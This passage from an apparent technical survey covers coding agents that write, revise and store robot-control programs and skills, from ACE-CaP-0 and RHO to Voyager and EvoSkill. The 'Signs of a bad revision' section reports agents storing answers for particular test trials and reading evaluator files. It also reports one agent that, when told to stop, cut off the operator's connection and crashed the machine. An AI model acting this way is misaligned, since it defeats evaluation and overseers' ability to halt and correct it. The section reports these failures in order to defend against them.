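A revision can even remove feedback from a program. The last change to the stacking program raised its success rate from 83% to 91%, and Kumar describes it as "freeze cubeB at place entry". This presumably means that the program stopped updating the lower cube's position once it began to place the upper one.

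*EmbodiedEvo* (2026) points out that editing code does not undo completed actions, so an agent that writes new code mid-episode has to work from the scene those actions left. Between runs, a reset restores the scene, so the agent can compare two versions of a program from the same starting point. A reset takes almost no time or effort in simulation, but on a real robot it takes longer and often needs a person.

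### Ten resets and a real robot

*ACE-CaP-0* (November 2026) applies the procedure to a real robot with two arms and three cameras. At each step, the coding agent can edit the program, ask a person for a demonstration, try something in simulation or run the program on the robot. People reset the scene for the agent's trials at most ten times per task. Resets for demonstrations and runs that need no human reset don't count toward this limit. The researchers then freeze the program and test it in 30 trials.

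To find out which kinds of help matter, they had the agent develop a program for plugging in a charger under six conditions:

| Condition | Success | Hours | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 | 0.86 million |
| Advice and human video on request | 73.3% | 3.8 | 0.75 million |
| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 86.7% | 3.7 | 0.73 million |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all given upfront | 53.3% | 7.2 | 1.16 million |
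| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation, all on demand | 100% | 2.6 | 1.09 million |
| Robot demonstrations upfront, then simulation only | 0% | 3.5 | 1.86 million |

In a robot demonstration, a person guides the arms through the task by hand while the system records video, the arms' paths and their joint positions at critical moments. A video of human hands shows the same strategy, but the agent has to translate it into gripper and arm motions. If the agent can run simulations on demand, it can build a small test of, for example, whether an approach path avoids an obstacle, and then check the answer on the robot.

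In the last condition, the agent refined its program through ten rounds in four parallel simulations and did not try it on the robot before the final test. The program failed to grasp the plug, so it never reached the socket. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind regions at close range. Code that relies on a depth reading near the plug therefore works in simulation, but on the robot that reading may be missing during the grasp. The researchers say the failure is consistent with this mismatch, though they did not test the explanation separately. One early trial on the robot would probably have exposed the problem.

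Each row of the table comes from a single development run. Thirty trials show how reliable one program is, but a second run under the same condition might have produced a much better or worse program. Robot demonstrations beat human video by four trials out of 30, which could easily be chance. Guidance given upfront did worse than written advice alone, although it included more information. The researchers argue that help is more useful when the agent asks for it while facing a difficulty. That is plausible, but the run with upfront guidance may also have been unlucky.

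With demonstrations and simulation both available on demand, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for eight tasks, which succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%):

| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Mean time (minutes) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a charger | 30 | 1.65 | 1.09 million |
| Put scattered chicken pieces on a plate | 29 | 1.12 | 0.75 million |
| Nest cups | 28 | 1.58 | 0.95 million |
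| Turn a parcel to a given orientation | 28 | 0.97 | 1.07 million |
| Uncap a bottle | 27 | 2.23 | 1.17 million |
| Put flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.37 | 0.92 million |
| Pack a pair of shoes | 27 | 2.27 | 1.87 million |
| Pack bags of bread | 25 | 1.93 | 2.14 million |

The charger row has the same success rate and token count as the best condition in the first table, so it is probably the same program. Without that row, the total is 191 of 210, or 91%, which is still high for programs that run without a person or language model. The programs process new camera data in every trial, but the evaluation describes no deliberate disturbances. It therefore measures reliability more than the ability to correct a motion under way.

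### Choosing what to change and when to stop

Three other systems from 2026 organize the search differently. *ASPIRE* gives the agent a detailed record of every function call (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In *RHO*, the agent can rewrite a whole directory of files, and the search maintains many versions at once (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026). *ENPIRE* runs the loop on real robots that reset their own scenes (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

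| System | Basis for the next change | When it stops | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act-Observe-Rewrite | Log and pictures of earlier runs | Task solved, or budget used up | 100%, 100% and 91% on three simulated tasks |
| ASPIRE | Record of each function call, then rival programs | Target score on development scenes, or last round | 99% on 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks |
| RHO | Scores and test runs across many files | End of the search budget | 70.0% on the CaP-Bench tasks, 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO |
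| ENPIRE | Logs of real runs, published methods, other agents' results | For pin insertion, 50 successes in a row | 99% on real tasks, with up to eight retries |

In one of ASPIRE's tasks, a simulated robot found a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to drive up to it. The agent could see from the record that detection had worked and that the navigation function had returned a planning error each time, because the robot's target point was too close to the table. The agent therefore left the detector and the grasp alone and had the robot try approaches from several directions. From a score of zero alone, it could not have known whether to change the detector, the grasp or the route.

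With Claude Opus 4.6, adding these records and the debugging they allow raised ASPIRE's average success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 14% to 62%. A second stage raised it to 72%. In that stage, the agent writes several programs per round, based on the three best so far and their remaining failures, so that it doesn't get stuck patching one strategy, as Kumar's stacking search did. The second stage helps stronger models less, adding at most two percentage points to their averages on the three groups of shorter tasks. It still helps them on individual hard tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave, where it raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 0% to 42%.

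RHO accepts a new version $R_{\text{new}}$ if it scores higher than its parent $R_{\text{old}}$ on a small batch $B$ of trials, usually two:

$$\sum_{\tau \in B} s_\tau(R_{\text{new}}) > \sum_{\tau \in B} s_\tau(R_{\text{old}})$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the reward in trial $\tau$, between 0 and 1. If the parent scores 0.2 and 0.9 and the new version scores 0.6 and 0.6, the sum rises from 1.1 to 1.2 and the new version passes, although it does worse on the second trial. To avoid losing what the parent did well, RHO tests accepted versions on a larger validation set and keeps a pool containing the best program for each validation trial. At the end it picks the version with the highest average.

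Elmaaroufi and colleagues ran 200 rounds of revision for the seven CaP-Bench tasks, at a cost of $2,821. RHO's chosen program succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70%) without calling a language model. CaP-Agent0 had scored 68.3%, with many model calls per trial. RHO's program did far better than CaP-Agent0 at the two-arm handover (86 against 20 successes in 100) and worse at re-stacking cubes (54 against 89). Single coding-agent sessions with no length limit produced programs that scored only 13 to 30%, because the agents stopped too early.

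RHO also shows that revising a program between runs can produce one that responds to feedback during a run. Its best program measures how far a grasped object is from the gripper and adjusts the placement to match. It also looks again after acting, checks one detector against another, and retries failed steps with a new plan. The search favoured such code even without deliberate disturbances to the scene, because grasps and detections fail often enough on their own.

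In ENPIRE, coding agents first use human feedback to build an automatic reset and success check for each task. These stay fixed while the agents improve the policy, which may be a program, a neural network or a combination of the two. When writing programs to push a T-shaped block into place, all three agents tested succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and motion vary between trials. The agents trained neural networks for pin insertion, so the result on that task is not evidence about programs.

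The 99% success rate also can't be compared with single-attempt rates, because a trial counts as a success if any of several attempts works. If eight attempts were independent, a policy that succeeds 44% of the time on each would reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues count retries on purpose, since a robot that recovers is useful.

The best evidence on when to stop revising comes from *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 470,000 simulated trials. Many of the programs also call a trained vision-language-action model. Success in separate test episodes rose from 50.3% for the first draft to 88.9% after four rounds of revision and 91.7% after eight, and continuing to 16 or 32 rounds changed it by about a percentage point. Most of the gain remained when the agent saw only a record of the actions and whether the run succeeded or failed, so an agent can do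 without privileged information from the simulator.

### Training the model that writes the code

All these systems store what they learn in the program and leave the language model unchanged. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model, a small open one called Qwen3.5-4B, to write better robot code, as CaP-RL did with single programs. The model still runs at test time, writing code actions in about 33 requests per episode. No finished program remains afterwards, because what the system learns is stored in the model's weights.

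The untrained model solved none of 240 test episodes on LIBERO, the original version of LIBERO-PRO. It solved 55.4% after training on example episodes produced by GPT-6 Astra, and 73.8% after reinforcement learning. On three groups of LIBERO-PRO tasks, it solved 78.5%. Fan and colleagues list ASPIRE at 71.7% on these groups, but that result is with Claude Opus 4.6, and ASPIRE has since scored well above 78.5% with newer models.

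Reinforcement learning has to work out which of some thirty requests deserves the credit for a success. For this the researchers train a second, much smaller network that reads the exact state of the simulator and estimates the chance of success, $V$. Apart from small penalties, the immediate credit for a request is the change it makes:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A grasp that raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.46 receives 0.06 in direct credit. A request that only takes a picture changes nothing in the scene, so it receives about zero direct credit, but it shares in the credit for later actions. The code-writing model never receives the exact state, and the second network is not used at test time.

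A person can read a revised program and run it a thousand times with little computation, but it covers only the tasks it was written for. A trained model can write code for a new task straight away, but each CaPtain episode took about seven minutes, and changes to a model's weights are much harder to inspect than changes to code.

### Signs of a bad revision

A higher score after a revision doesn't always mean a better program. The most common problem is overfitting to the development scenes, which shows up as a higher score there than in new scenes. Selection alone can create such a gap. Suppose an agent writes ten programs that each succeed 60% of the time and tests each in 15 scenes. The best of the ten will score about 79% on average in those tests, but only 60% in new scenes. ASPIRE therefore tests the final program once, in scenes that played no part in the search. In RHO's CaP-Bench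 run, the training and validation trials were the same ten per task, which makes overfitting more likely, but the chosen program solved 49 of those 70 trials and 490 of all 700, or 70% in both cases. Lai and colleagues accept a revision only if success in training episodes rises without major losses elsewhere. When they dropped this check on one benchmark, test success fell.

A program may also succeed by using something that exists only in the simulator or the test. The signs are calls that return true object positions or reset the scene, code that reads the evaluator's files, and stored answers for particular trials. Elmaaroufi and colleagues found such stored answers in early runs of RHO. When they told one agent to stop, it cut off the operator's connection and crashed the computer by flooding it with processes. The researchers now keep the evaluator and test data out of the agent's reach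 and reject any version that alters protected files. Xiao and colleagues remove the calls for true positions and resets before scoring a program in simulation. The charger program that failed at the plug had a milder form of the problem. It used only permitted sensors but relied on depth readings that were unrealistically good.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a training reward is not an independent check. If the same data shape both the policy and its scorer, the score may rise only because the policy has learned to exploit the scorer.

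Numbers tuned to a single layout are easier to spot, because they appear in the code as fixed coordinates, waiting times or sizes, like the object sizes in the task code that HexaShell's developers abandoned. Fan and colleagues guard against a similar habit in training by hiding some of the pixel coordinates from earlier in an episode, so that the model has to find the object in the current picture. Some constants are reasonable, though. Kumar's 2.5 cm correction worked in four random repeats. If it represents the distance from a cube's visible surface to its centre, it is right for every cube of that size but wrong for a larger one. Moving the objects and changing their sizes would show which numbers the program should have measured.

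## Storing programs as skills for reuse

An agent can save a program that works and call it from later programs, as CaP-Agent0 does with its nine helper functions. The best-known early system of this kind is *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which plays Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks that players can dig up, carry and place. Players start with nothing, chop wood to make tools that can dig stone, and then make better tools from stone, iron and finally diamond. *VOYAGER* has GPT-4 play by writing programs, and stores the ones that work.

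Voyager controls a Minecraft player by calling functions in Mineflayer, a JavaScript library, instead of looking at the screen and pressing keys. Mineflayer also provides the exact names and positions of nearby blocks, so Voyager avoids most of the perception problems that robot programs face.

### How a program gets into the library

Voyager starts with a *curriculum*, a prompt for GPT-4 to propose one new task that is not too hard for the bot at that point, such as mining three logs. GPT-4 receives the bot's inventory, its surroundings, and lists of the tasks the bot has completed and failed. The harness adds more information as the bot progresses, including nearby creatures after five completed tasks and the bot's health after fifteen. The prompt rules out building and planting because the text reports don't show whether these tasks have succeeded.

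GPT-4 then receives a second prompt to write a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt lists primitives that Wang and colleagues wrote on top of Mineflayer, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem`, `killMob` and `exploreUntil`, along with up to five skills from the library. The function must be reusable and check for the items it needs. It may not contain infinite loops or *event listeners*, code that runs whenever a particular event happens in the game, such as the bot taking damage.

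The harness runs the function and collects three kinds of feedback for the next version:

- Messages from the game functions report progress and obstacles, for example that the bot needs two more planks to make a stick.
- Execution errors reveal invalid code. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the error showed that no such item exists, and it made a wooden axe instead.
- A self-check uses another GPT-4 prompt, which receives the task and the bot's state after the run. It returns a verdict and, after a failure, advice.

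GPT-4 has up to four rounds to write a function that passes the self-check before the curriculum moves on. If the function passes, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and an *embedding model* turns the description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The library stores the function under those numbers.

The self-check looks only at the final state, so it can easily pass a program that did not do its task. One example in its prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the bot has killed a zombie, although the flesh could come from an earlier fight. Another accepts an eating task whenever the hunger bar is full, so a function that does nothing would pass if the bot was not hungry at the start. Wang and colleagues report that the check also sometimes rejected successes, failing to accept spider string as evidence that the bot had killed a spider.

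### One stored skill, line by line

One of the stored skills in the paper is `catchFiveFishSafely`. This version is shorter, with simpler names for some of the details:

```
async function catchFiveFishSafely(bot) {
  let rod = findItem(bot, "fishing_rod");
  if (!rod) {
    await craftFishingRod(bot);          // another skill
    rod = findItem(bot, "fishing_rod");
  }
  let water;
  while (!water) {
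    water = await exploreUntil(bot, direction, 60, seesWater);
  }
  await bot.pathfinder.goto(pointAbove(water));
  await bot.lookAt(water.position);
  await bot.equip(rod, "hand");
  for (let i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    try { await bot.fish(); }
    catch (error) {
      if (error.message === "Fishing cancelled") i--;   // try again
      else throw error;
    }
  }
}
```

The function first checks the inventory for a fishing rod. If there is none, it calls a skill that makes one and checks again. The keyword `await` makes the function wait for a call to finish before going on, so these calls block, as `drive_to(100)` does in the cart example.

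The `while` loop searches for water. `exploreUntil` walks in one direction for up to 60 seconds and checks once a second for water within 32 blocks. This part is closed-loop, because the length of the walk depends on new observations. If it finds no water in that time, the loop starts another walk in the same direction. The instructions in the prompt were to choose a random direction each time and avoid infinite loops, but in a desert this loop might never end.

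The function stores the water's position and does not check it again. `goto` and `fish` both use feedback that doesn't appear in the skill's code. During `goto`, Mineflayer's pathfinder keeps reading the bot's position as it steers, and `fish` casts the line and waits until something bites.

The `for` loop repeats a cast if Mineflayer reports that the fishing was cancelled, but it doesn't check the inventory. Like the button-pressing loop in HexaShell, it counts its own actions, so five catches count as five fish even if some of them were other items.

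If a zombie attacks during a cast, the bot keeps fishing. Despite the word "safely" in its name, the function never checks the bot's health or checks for monsters. If the attack cancels the cast, the bot casts again. If the bot dies, Voyager revives it with its inventory intact, possibly away from the water. The code that finds and walks to the water comes before the `for` loop, so if the function is still running after the bot revives, it would not take the bot back to the water.

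An event listener could have dealt with the zombie. The example code for *mineflayer pvp*, a plugin that makes the bot fight, uses a listener to start an attack when a player types "fight me" and stop it when a player types "stop". The listener keeps running during the attack, so it can interrupt the fight, much as a higher rule can interrupt a lower one in Nilsson's remedy, but Voyager's prompt forbids event listeners. Voyager's `killMob` uses the same plugin, so a skill can include a whole fight in one line, but the fight has to be planned in advance and the skill has to wait for it to end.

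A missing block causes a less obvious failure. According to *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), a developer's notes on Voyager's code, `mineBlock` searches within 32 blocks and, if it finds nothing, writes a message telling the bot to explore first. GPT-4 receives that message after the run, but the running program doesn't check it. Another stored skill, for mining ten blocks of cobbled deepslate, calls `mineBlock` and then reports that it has mined ten, regardless of the result.

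Voyager's Minecraft bot is probably safe from attack while GPT-4 is writing a program. *Project structure of: MineDojo/Voyager*, an index of the system's source files, lists pause and unpause functions in the file that connects Voyager to the game server. The harness probably uses them between programs. If so, a zombie can't move while GPT-4 is writing, and can attack only while a program is running, when GPT-4 can't respond.

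This skill is therefore a plan with a few feedback loops. It responds to the distance to water, obstacles along the path, bites and cancelled casts, but not to danger, because its author included no test for danger and the prompt ruled out the most direct way to add one.

### Finding and combining skills

Suppose the curriculum next proposes cooking five cod. GPT-3.5 first writes a general suggestion, such as to catch the fish and cook them in a furnace. The harness adds any feedback from the game, turns the text into numbers with the same embedding model and looks for the stored descriptions whose numbers are most similar. A common measure of similarity between a query $q$ and a description $d$ is

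$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Real embeddings have more than a thousand numbers with no simple meaning. For illustration, let three numbers stand for water, furnaces and other materials, and let the query be (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Stored skill | Numbers for its description | Similarity to the query |
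|---|---|---|
| `catchFiveFishSafely` | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| `smeltFiveRawIron` | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| `fillBucketWithWater` | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| `craftWoodenPlanks` | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

Voyager puts the five best matches into the prompt. With the two best skills here, GPT-4 could write:

```
async function cookFiveCod(bot) {
  await catchFiveFishSafely(bot);
  await placeFurnace(bot);                  // steps copied from smeltFiveRawIron
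  await smeltItem(bot, "cod", "coal", 5);
}
```

The new function calls the fishing skill but only borrows code from the smelting skill, which is hard-coded for five raw iron. GPT-4 was supposed to write general functions, but the curriculum's tasks specify quantities. The notes on Voyager's code list both `mineTenCobblestone` and `mineEightCobblestone`, though one function that takes the number as an input would be enough.

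A skill that calls other skills also inherits their faults. Suppose the five catches are three cod, a salmon and a pufferfish. The fishing skill finishes normally, and the problem appears only when `smeltItem` runs out of cod. GPT-4 can change `cookFiveCod` to count the cod and fish again, but the fishing skill remains unchanged, so the next program that calls it has the same problem.

`craftWoodenPlanks`, which the paper prints as an example of a stored skill, has a more serious fault. In outline, it works like this:

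```
const log = logNames.find(inInventory);     // look for any kind of log
if (!log) await mineWoodLog(bot);           // none, so get one
const plank = plankNames[logNames.indexOf(log)];
await craftItem(bot, plank, 1);
```

If the bot has an oak log, `log` is "oak_log" and the function makes oak planks. If the bot has no logs, the function mines one but does not check the inventory again, so `log` stays empty. `plank` is then empty too, and `craftItem` raises an error because it has no item to make. The skill presumably passed its self-check in a run that began with a log in the inventory.

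Suppose `craftFishingRod` calls `craftWoodenPlanks` to get wood for sticks, and the bot has no wood. The error stops `craftWoodenPlanks`, then `craftFishingRod`, then `catchFiveFishSafely`, whose `try` covers only the casts, and finally `cookFiveCod`, so the bot never reaches the water. GPT-4 receives the error and writes another version of `cookFiveCod`. The bot now has a log from the failed run, so `craftWoodenPlanks` works. GPT-4's change seems to have fixed the problem, but the fault is still in the library and will cause another error the next time the wood runs out.

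Voyager can store a new version of a skill, and one example in the paper has "V2" in its name. But its algorithm adds functions only when a new task succeeds, and has no step that traces a failure back to an old skill and repairs it. Small faults therefore matter more as the library grows. If a program depends on five skills that each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five work only 77% of the time.

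### What the library added

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, each for 160 rounds of writing and running code. It collected 63 different items on average. The best of three other agent designs, a version of AutoGPT adapted for the game, collected about 19. AutoGPT splits a goal into smaller ones and works through them. Voyager made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average and its first iron tool after 21, compared with 92 and 135 for AutoGPT. Voyager made diamond tools in one run, after 102 rounds, and AutoGPT never did.

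These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. The tests that removed or replaced parts of the system are more useful here. Picking the next item at random, instead of having GPT-4 choose it, cut the number of items found by 93%, since many items can't be obtained without others. Removing the self-check cut the number by 73%. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

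Voyager's skill library mattered less early on than later. Without it, Voyager took 7 rounds to make a wooden tool and 9 to make a stone one, compared with 11 for a stone tool with the library. Progress without the library later levelled off, and Voyager didn't make a diamond tool in any of those three runs.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly what stored skills contribute in a separate experiment. They emptied the bot's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each and up to 50 rounds per attempt. The table gives the average number of rounds and the number of successes.

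| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | none |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |

The library made Voyager faster on all four tasks but raised its successes only from 11 to 12 of 12. It also helped a different agent, AutoGPT, whose successes rose from none to four, but it did not make up for the parts of Voyager that AutoGPT lacked. Since both agents used GPT-4 to split these tasks into steps, Voyager's self-check probably explains much of the remaining gap between them.

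Finding the right skill was a smaller problem. Voyager ranked it first in 80.2% of 309 retrieval tests and among the top five in 96.5%. These figures don't measure whether the skill's code works in the new situation.

### Adding pictures

Voyager's text reports can't show whether a wall is straight. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and added screenshots from the bot's point of view to all three prompts used for proposing tasks, writing code and checking results. It also changed the prompts to encourage building. In 50 rounds of free play, the system built 2.75 different structures on average.

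In a separate test, they asked the bot to build five specific structures, ten times each, with half the attempts in flat worlds and half in ordinary ones. The self-check passed 20 of the 50 attempts, but the researchers inspected the results and counted 18 successes. Both false successes were among the four pyramids that the check passed. If a system stores every program that passes, such an error adds a faulty program to the library. The bot succeeded 12 times in flat worlds and 6 times in ordinary ones, because it often failed to find a suitable place to build on uneven ground.

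The harness takes one screenshot per round, which the model uses to evaluate the result and write the next version of the program. The screenshots did not make the running programs more responsive, so a function that puts a block in the wrong place still runs to the end.

Pictures did not improve resource gathering either. With GPT-4o and the original style of prompt, Voyager needed 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 in the 2023 results. With screenshots added, it needed 9 and 19. GPT-4o may have needed more rounds because the prompts suited the older model.

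A hint in the prompt may have helped more. The bot built stairs in six of ten attempts but a plain wall in only two, although a wall seems easier. Smyth and Suglia suggest that the stairs went better because the stairs prompt described a staircase as a row of poles, each taller than the last, while the wall prompt had no such hint.

### From stored code to written guidance

By 2026, many agents stored this kind of advice as skills. According to Brainwires, which makes an agent framework, Anthropic developed the most common format, Agent Skills, which was released as an open specification on 18 December 2025. The format's *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing a text file called `SKILL.md`. The file begins with a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, followed by instructions in any form. The folder may also contain programs, reference documents and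 templates.

An agent loads a skill in stages. At the start it reads only the names and descriptions, at about 100 tokens per skill, so a library of 200 takes up about 20,000 tokens. When a description fits the task, the agent reads the full instructions, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, and it opens other files only when it needs them. The model chooses skills by reading their descriptions, whereas Voyager used a numerical search. A vague description like "Helps with PDFs" therefore makes it harder for the model to choose the right skill.

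People write most such skills by hand. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with three agents. The first answers training questions. The second compares the first agent's wrong answers with the correct ones and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one. The third writes the skill folder. The system then tests the first agent with the new folder on separate questions and keeps a small set of the best versions.

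Alzubi and colleagues used Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5 throughout. On OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins, the share of exact answers rose from 60.6% to between 63.4% and 65.8% in single runs, and to about 68% when they combined the skills from several runs. On SealQA, which tests web search when sources conflict, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

They also took a skill that the system had developed on SealQA and used it unchanged on BrowseComp, another set of search questions. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, a difference of about seven of the 128 questions, which could be chance. They ran each OfficeQA configuration only once. The selection step is also noisy. It used only 17 questions on OfficeQA, so one answer changed a version's score by almost six percentage points.

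They argue that skills transfer better than optimized prompts or code, which depend on a particular task and model. The results don't test this, because the experiments compared the agent only with the same agent without skills, and every run used the same model. Voyager's stored code had already worked in a new world and helped a different agent.

### When a model has to interpret the skill

The skill transferred to BrowseComp contains only text instructions. It instructs the agent to list the possible meanings of an ambiguous word before searching, to check at least three independent sources, and to try several wordings before giving up. A program could count the sources, but it would struggle to judge whether two news stories rely on the same press release, which a language model can often do. However, nothing raises an error if the model stops after two sources.

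The fishing skill shows the same trade-off. As text, it might read: "Fish until you have five cod. Deal with any monster before casting again. If fishing keeps failing, make sure you are still next to the water." These three sentences cover the wrong fish, the zombie and the revived bot without a separate test for each way these problems could appear in the bot's state. The model can also apply them to cases the author didn't consider, such as water that has frozen over.

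However, following the text takes at least one model call per cast, while the stored function makes five casts without any. The text improves decisions between actions, but it can't add feedback during an action such as a cast. Unless the game function can return early, the model learns about the zombie only after `fish` has finished.

Errors in written instructions also have different effects from errors in code. One OfficeQA skill combines text with a Python program that adjusts dollar amounts for inflation and fits a straight line to them. According to the instructions printed in the paper, the agent should run `analyze_timeseries.py`, but the file in the folder is called `analysis.py`. A program that called the missing file would crash, as `craftWoodenPlanks` does when it passes on an empty name. A model can look in the folder, find the other file and carry on, but the same flexibility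 allows it to depart from correct instructions.

The inflation skill also shows why the format allows code. To convert $318.44 from April 1970 into March 1970 dollars, the program multiplies it by the March price index, 38.8, and divides by the April index, 39.0, which gives $316.81. The model has to find the right figures in the bulletins, where each table may look different, but the calculation is always the same, so the model doesn't need to work it out each time.

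Skills stored as text are harder to test than skills stored as code. A function that has passed a thousand trials will run the same code in the next one, but a text skill's success rate depends on both the text and the model using it, so replacing the model can change that rate. Text skills can still work well, as HexaShell's pages of guidance did.

A stored function can be the whole of $P$ in the formula for a policy. A page of guidance becomes part of a policy only when a model reads it together with the latest observation, so an agent that has to act without calling a model needs its skills stored as code.

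## Running the finished program without the model

A *frozen program* runs unchanged and makes no calls to the model that wrote it, as ACE-CaP-0's programs did in their final trials. It can act within milliseconds and costs very little per run, but it can respond only in ways already written into its code. In Ge and colleagues' comparison, programs written in advance did worse than a model that decided what to do after every tool call, but the model writing the programs could not test them first. Several studies from autumn 2026 tested programs that a coding agent had already run and revised.

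### The same model with and without practice

Kuroki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra four tasks in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. For each task, the model received ten successful demonstrations and wrote a program. The harness ran the program in ten training scenes and returned the observations, actions and errors, which the model used to revise the program. The harness also ran the program in ten validation scenes, but reported only the success rate to the model. After five versions, the harness froze the one with the best validation score and tested it in 30 new scenes.

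In the online condition, the same model received the same demonstrations and sensor data but steered the robot directly, which took an average of 52.6 calls per trial.

| Successes in 30 trials | Faucet off | Drawer open | Object to sink | Microwave on | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the program | 10 | 1 | 8 | 15 | 28.3% |
| Revised program, frozen | 17 | 21 | 23 | 16 | 64.2% |
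| Same model online | 21 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 51.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, a trained network | 20 | 17 | 27 | 11 | 62.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the first draft and the online model, because neither had practised. The online model succeeded 62 times and the first draft 34, which agrees with Ge and colleagues' result. Revision raised the program's successes from 34 to 77, so the frozen program's lead seems to come more from practice than from being a program. An online model with notes from the same training scenes might also have improved, as HexaShell's did with written guidance, but the study didn't test this.

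Chance would produce a gap as large as 77 to 62 about once in twenty comparisons. The online model led by only four trials on the faucet, which could easily be luck. The programs also vary from one development run to the next. In a smaller experiment with the same sensor data, the faucet program succeeded in all ten test scenes and the microwave program in only one.

Slow replies did not count against the online model, since the researchers limited each trial by simulation steps and not by the clock.

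### What the programs could see

The sensor data included pictures from three cameras, depth, contact signals and the robot's joint positions. They also included labels from the simulator that named the object or part each pixel belonged to. A real robot needs a vision model to estimate these labels.

Kuroki and colleagues measured how much this helped by developing new programs with some of the data removed. They used five training scenes, three versions and ten test scenes per task. Mean success was 65% with all the data, 35% without the labels, and 22.5% with camera images but no labels, depth or contact signals. Without the labels, the program for moving an object to the sink succeeded once, down from six times. Removing only depth or only contact signals did no measurable harm.

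Each figure comes from a single development run per task, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 26 to 14 successes in 40 trials is probably real. The labels favour the programs over GR00T N1.5, which worked from camera images and the robot's state, but not over the online model, which also had the labels.

For a test on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1, the researchers replaced the labels, which a real robot doesn't have, with the output of JEV-1.14, a separate model from the company TypeSafe. JEV-1.14 marked the target's region in the camera image, and the program combined that region with depth points to estimate the target's position. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and revised the programs in simulation, without demonstrations. On the robot, they ran 50 times a second. The program chose how to walk and where to put the head and hands, and another controller, SONIC, turned those choices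 into whole-body motions.

The robot closed a drawer in four of five trials and a refrigerator door in three of five. It walked to a refrigerator or cabinet and stopped in front of it in four of five. People first adjusted a few settings, such as target distances, to fit the room. Fifteen trials of tasks that need no grasping are weak evidence of reliability, but they show that a generated program can control a real robot in a closed loop at 50 steps a second, which no current language model could do by choosing each step itself. The program ran without the language model that wrote it but relied on another model for vision.

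### Finished programs as references for new ones

The four programs also served as a small library that the model could read and borrow from when it wrote a new program. Voyager instead stored functions and called them. Kuroki and colleagues tested their library on nine further kitchen tasks. The model received five demonstrations of each task, revised its program once after five training runs, and tested it in ten scenes. The researchers repeated the whole process three times.

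Mean success was 45.2% with no reference programs, 41.5% with the four first drafts and 57.0% with the four revised programs. The revised programs beat the drafts in all three repetitions. Their advantage over using no reference programs is less certain, because the averages varied by about 10 percentage points between repetitions.

Using weak code as a reference could sharply lower the model's success rate. When moving an object from the sink back to the counter, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials with no reference, 0 with the drafts and 21 with the revised programs. But revision did not make the programs better references for every task. When turning off the microwave, the model succeeded in 1 trial with no reference, 23 with the drafts and 18 with the revised programs. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that revision may have tied some code too closely to its original task. The four programs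 together grew from 622 conditional branches to 741, and a branch that helps with one task may interfere with another.

### Planning two replies ahead

Outside a simulator, the world usually keeps moving while a model generates a reply. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied browser games that never pause, played by an agent that sees only the screen. Their harness takes a screenshot and sends an action every 200 milliseconds. A model that takes seconds to reply can keep playing only if it has queued enough actions to cover the wait.

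Suppose every reply takes $L$ seconds. When the harness sends the model a picture, the queue holds actions for the next $P$ seconds. If $P$ is less than $L$, the queue runs out before the reply arrives, so

$$P \ge L$$

The reply adds a chunk of new actions lasting $C$ seconds. The model can work on only one request at a time, so at least $L$ seconds pass before the next chunk arrives. The new chunk has to last that long too:

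$$C \ge L$$

The new actions start only after the queued ones have finished. The last of them therefore runs $P + C$ seconds after the picture that the model used to choose it, and

$$P + C \ge 2L$$

The open model Qwen3.8-27B took a median of 4.28 seconds to reply in the better of two configurations. At that speed, it has to plan at least 8.56 seconds ahead, or about 43 game steps. A smaller model that replies in 2.57 seconds still has to plan more than five seconds ahead.

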